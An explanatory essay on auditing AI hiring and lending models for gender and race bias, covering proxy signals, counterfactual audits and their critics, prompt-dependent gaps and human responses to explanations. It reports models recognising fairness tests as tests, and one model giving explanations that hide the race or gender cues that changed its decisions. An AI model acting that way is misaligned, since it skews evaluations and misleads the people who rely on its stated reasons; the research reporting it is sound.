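Resumes without names can still reveal gender and ethnicity, just as redaction left gender recoverable in the admissions study. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless resumes for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. Language models identified ethnicity from these details with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity.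 Across 18 models, the hiring results tended to favor resumes with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. An audit that swapped names would have missed this pattern because the resumes had no names. The details were deliberately stereotyped, such as building PCs for men and baking for women, so ordinary resumes probably reveal less.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gap comes from names and pronouns. They created male and female versions of 2,484 resumes and asked five language models to estimate a salary for each, acting either as a recruiter or as a senior hiring expert. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording. For example, female candidates were described as "empathetic" or a "people manager", and male candidates as "decisive" or a "technical lead". In both roles, every model gave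 the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

The researchers then used identical wording in both versions of 300 resumes. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, that effect accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. An audit that changed only those signals would have missed the rest. But "technical lead" and "people manager" describe different work, so an employer might be able to defend part of the gap.

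An auditor can respond by changing more signals, but must then decide whether each one is a sign of the applicant's sex or a qualification. If a signal is both, it is better to leave it unchanged and measure separately how much of the gap between groups it accounts for.

### Applicants unlike anyone in the data

Changing only one attribute can produce records that match no real person. In the Adult census data, nearly everyone recorded as a husband is a man. An auditor who changes only the sex in these records creates thousands of female husbands, and the model has had almost no examples of them to learn from.

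The result can then depend on chance differences in training. Suppose a lender's records contain only married applicants, with every woman listed as a wife and every man as a husband. The three models below give the same score as one another for each applicant in the records.

| Model | Points for "female" | Points for "wife" | Wife's score relative to a similar husband's | Change when only her sex is reset |
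|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| B | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −10 | +6 | −4 | +10 |

All three models put wives at the same disadvantage, but the audit finds a moderate bias in model A, none in model B and a large one in model C. The auditor cannot use records of real applicants to tell which result is right, because the models differ only on people who are not in those records. If the auditor also changes "wife" to "husband", the score changes by 4 points in all three models. Changing related features together therefore partly solves the problem, but most features are not related as neatly as these two.

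The problem is smaller when the auditor edits only a name. A resume with a different name usually still describes a plausible person, and the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment treated such resumes as real applications. The problem grows as the auditor changes more signals to improve coverage.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, object that inserting demographic signals into resumes by hand breaks the natural relationships between attributes. They instead built 60,800 resumes for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience and place of residence vary with race and sex roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the indirect effect of a protected attribute on a language model's score into two parts:

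indirect effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, while name and state of residence count as proxies. Measuring their effects on scores separately can reveal disparities that cancel out. If a group gains 3 points through its qualifications and loses 3 through its names, a comparison of average scores shows no gap. Separate measurement also captures the effect of qualifications, which a name swap leaves out.

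Even the resumes made by Yu and colleagues contain unrealistic people, because the researchers drew first names according to sex and age only and used race only for surnames. A distinctively African-American first name is therefore as likely on a White applicant's resume as on a Black applicant's of the same sex and age. The researchers also say their division into qualifications and proxies is only one plausible choice. A path through education can still carry discrimination if the system gives education the wrong weight.

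### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

The causal audit in the previous section was meant to show how Anna would have scored if she had been a man all along. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that looking for discrimination this way would be a mistake even if someone could change a person's race or sex.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant.

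A causal analysis of this case draws arrows from sex to choice of department, from sex to admission, and from department to admission. It then holds the department fixed and treats the remaining effect of sex as the direct effect. This calculation assumes modularity, that is, that one arrow can change without changing the others. Here, that means sex would still mean the same thing and affect admission in the same way if men and women chose the same departments.

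Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption by comparing sex to religion. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex is as a social category, so an analyst cannot remove it and still be studying sex.

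The other half of their argument concerns what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind. But earlobes have no social meaning, so the rejection isn't wrong in the way that sex discrimination is. Sex matters because it shapes how people are educated, what careers others expect of them and how they are treated. An analysis that removes these social effects to isolate the effect of sex "on its own" leaves out what makes sex discrimination a concern. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that finding discrimination requires an account of the social practices that make up a category and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated.

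Auditors can reply that they do not need to change anyone's sex. They can change a name and some pronouns and check whether the score moves. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say a similar position predominates among causal inference researchers, who define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and commonly equate it with disparate treatment. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many consider audit studies the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Courts have reasoned similarly. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a US decision in which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same.

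The reply is convincing for a narrow claim. If a system rates the same letter 3 points higher under a man's name, it responds to signals of sex, whatever sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that someone can change a single feature for an individual, for example by describing a candidate as a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, but they object to what researchers conclude from the result.

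However, the reply still leaves an auditor to decide which signals to change. Isley and colleagues changed sorority memberships but left nursing jobs alone, which treats a sorority as a sign of sex and nursing as a fact about the applicant's career. Measurement can't settle what belongs to the category of sex, so this choice depends on the auditor's judgment. The criticism is strongest against the causal audit, which requires a description of the life Anna would have led as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that such methods might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

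### Bias that appears in realistic settings

An audit result may also hold only for the prompt the auditor used. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates whose resumes differed only in signals of race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models they tested.

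The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates (in that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet). The gaps reached about 12 points and always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

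In another test, models still showed bias after the researchers replaced names with membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. College can signal more than race, but editing the models' internal representation of race reduced this gap too.

That edit was the researchers' remedy. At each layer, they took the scaled difference between two groups' average internal numbers, much as in the mortgage study, to get a direction u for race and another for gender. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. While the model read an application, they replaced its internal numbers v with

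v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along a direction and the sum covers race and gender. Every application then sits at the midpoint on both. The researchers had derived the directions from an artificial dataset, but the edit worked on real resumes. It reduced gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two models but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates the smaller Gemma 3 accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made this model more lenient. Even if race and gender gaps of 12 points each had closed entirely through higher rates for the disadvantaged groups, the average would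 have risen by only 12 points.

These models are now more than a year old, and audits from 2026 have mixed results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Every later model favored Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. Most later models also favored women, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

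*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women on Japanese resumes too, and that telling the models to be neutral made no meaningful difference. But Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on whether the auditor asks for a callback or a salary, although the studies also used different models and signals.

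In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was at least comparable to any racial difference they measured in rankings.

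When all the candidates in a list had the same application, models asked about the purpose of the request called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked these candidates equally every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. Such ties are reasonable, but they do not show how a model treats candidates whose applications differ in quality. The researchers therefore also tested the models on candidates of varying quality, with each racial group equally represented at every level. Models then volunteered that the request was a test only 2% of the time.

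This null result does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without a company description. Their test could also have missed small effects, since it reliably recovered planted ranking differences of 0.25 positions or more, but not those of 0.05 or 0.10. An employer's best response to these findings is to audit the exact model, prompt and cutoff it uses, and to repeat the audit whenever one of them changes.

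### What people do with an explanation

Many systems leave the final decision to a person, and an audit of the score does not measure how that person responds to it. Goyal and colleagues measured such responses in a loan experiment with a biased model that used either gender or a proxy for it, the applicant's university.

Each participant judged ten applicants, was told about the model's bias, and then judged ten more. In both rounds, the model predicted that two of five women and three of five men would repay on time, so women's predicted repayment rate was two thirds of men's. The researchers compared participants who saw a chart of each feature's contribution with participants who saw only the prediction.

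| Effect of the chart in the first round | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a 5-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women accepted, in percentage points | −13 | −7 |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Some participants in the university version adopted the model's assessment of the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college.

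Before the second round, all participants learned that women's predicted repayment rate had been less than 80% of men's. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others learned only that a model can use one feature as a stand-in for another, with ZIP code and race as the example.

| Effect of disclosure when university was shown | Fairness rating | Women accepted, in points | Women's rate divided by men's |
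|---|---|---|---|
| With the chart, bias only | −0.43 | +7 | +0.10 |
| With the chart, bias and college associations | −0.66 | +10 | +0.16 |
| Without the chart, bias and college associations | −0.42 | +8 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |

For people who had the chart, the improvement mostly undid the harm the chart had caused. Those who had seen everything produced a ratio only 0.03 higher than people who had seen neither the chart nor any disclosure, and that difference could be chance. Everyone answered questions about fairness before receiving the disclosure, so those questions may have contributed to the change.

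Telling people about a bias may not be enough, because they tend to follow a model's advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened resumes with simulated AI advice that favored some races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the advice up to 90% of the time. One participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, it probably had a good reason.

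A model's written reasons can be less informative than the chart. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one resume under the name Tamika Williams, saying her technical skills would transfer from the military. It rejected the same resume under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Developers can also make explanation methods give misleading reassurance about a model.

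### What an audit report should state

An auditor who reports only "no bias found" leaves readers to guess what the audit tested. The report should list the signals the auditor changed and the relevant ones left unchanged, and explain what each unchanged signal may reveal about the protected attribute. The loan experiment suggests that the report should identify which universities are women's colleges, rather than just list "university" as a signal.

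An audit report should state the baseline, meaning the values the auditor reset each signal to and the prompt, model and cutoff the auditor held fixed. Barach's results on the Adult data are hard to interpret because the effect of the age reset is unclear. For a language model, the report should also state whether the auditor planted a known difference and how small a difference the test could detect.

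Counterfactual audit reports should include individual score changes as well as the average. If a new name raises half of women's scores by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5, the average change is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found changes without a consistent direction when only the name on a resume differed, and notes that disparate-impact tests do not detect them. Counterfactual audits can detect these changes, but readers won't see them if the report gives only the average.

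Finally, the report should give the gap between groups that remains after the reset. For the employer with the 30-point bonus, it might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signals changed | Name, pronouns and the entry for sex |
| Signals left alone | Gaps in employment (more common among women, partly because of maternity leave), college, memberships and hobbies |
| Baseline | Every applicant rescored as a man, with the current model and a cutoff of 60 |
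| Changes in score | None for any applicant |
| Remaining gap | 80% of men and 50% of women receive interviews, a ratio of 0.63, entirely because of gaps in employment |
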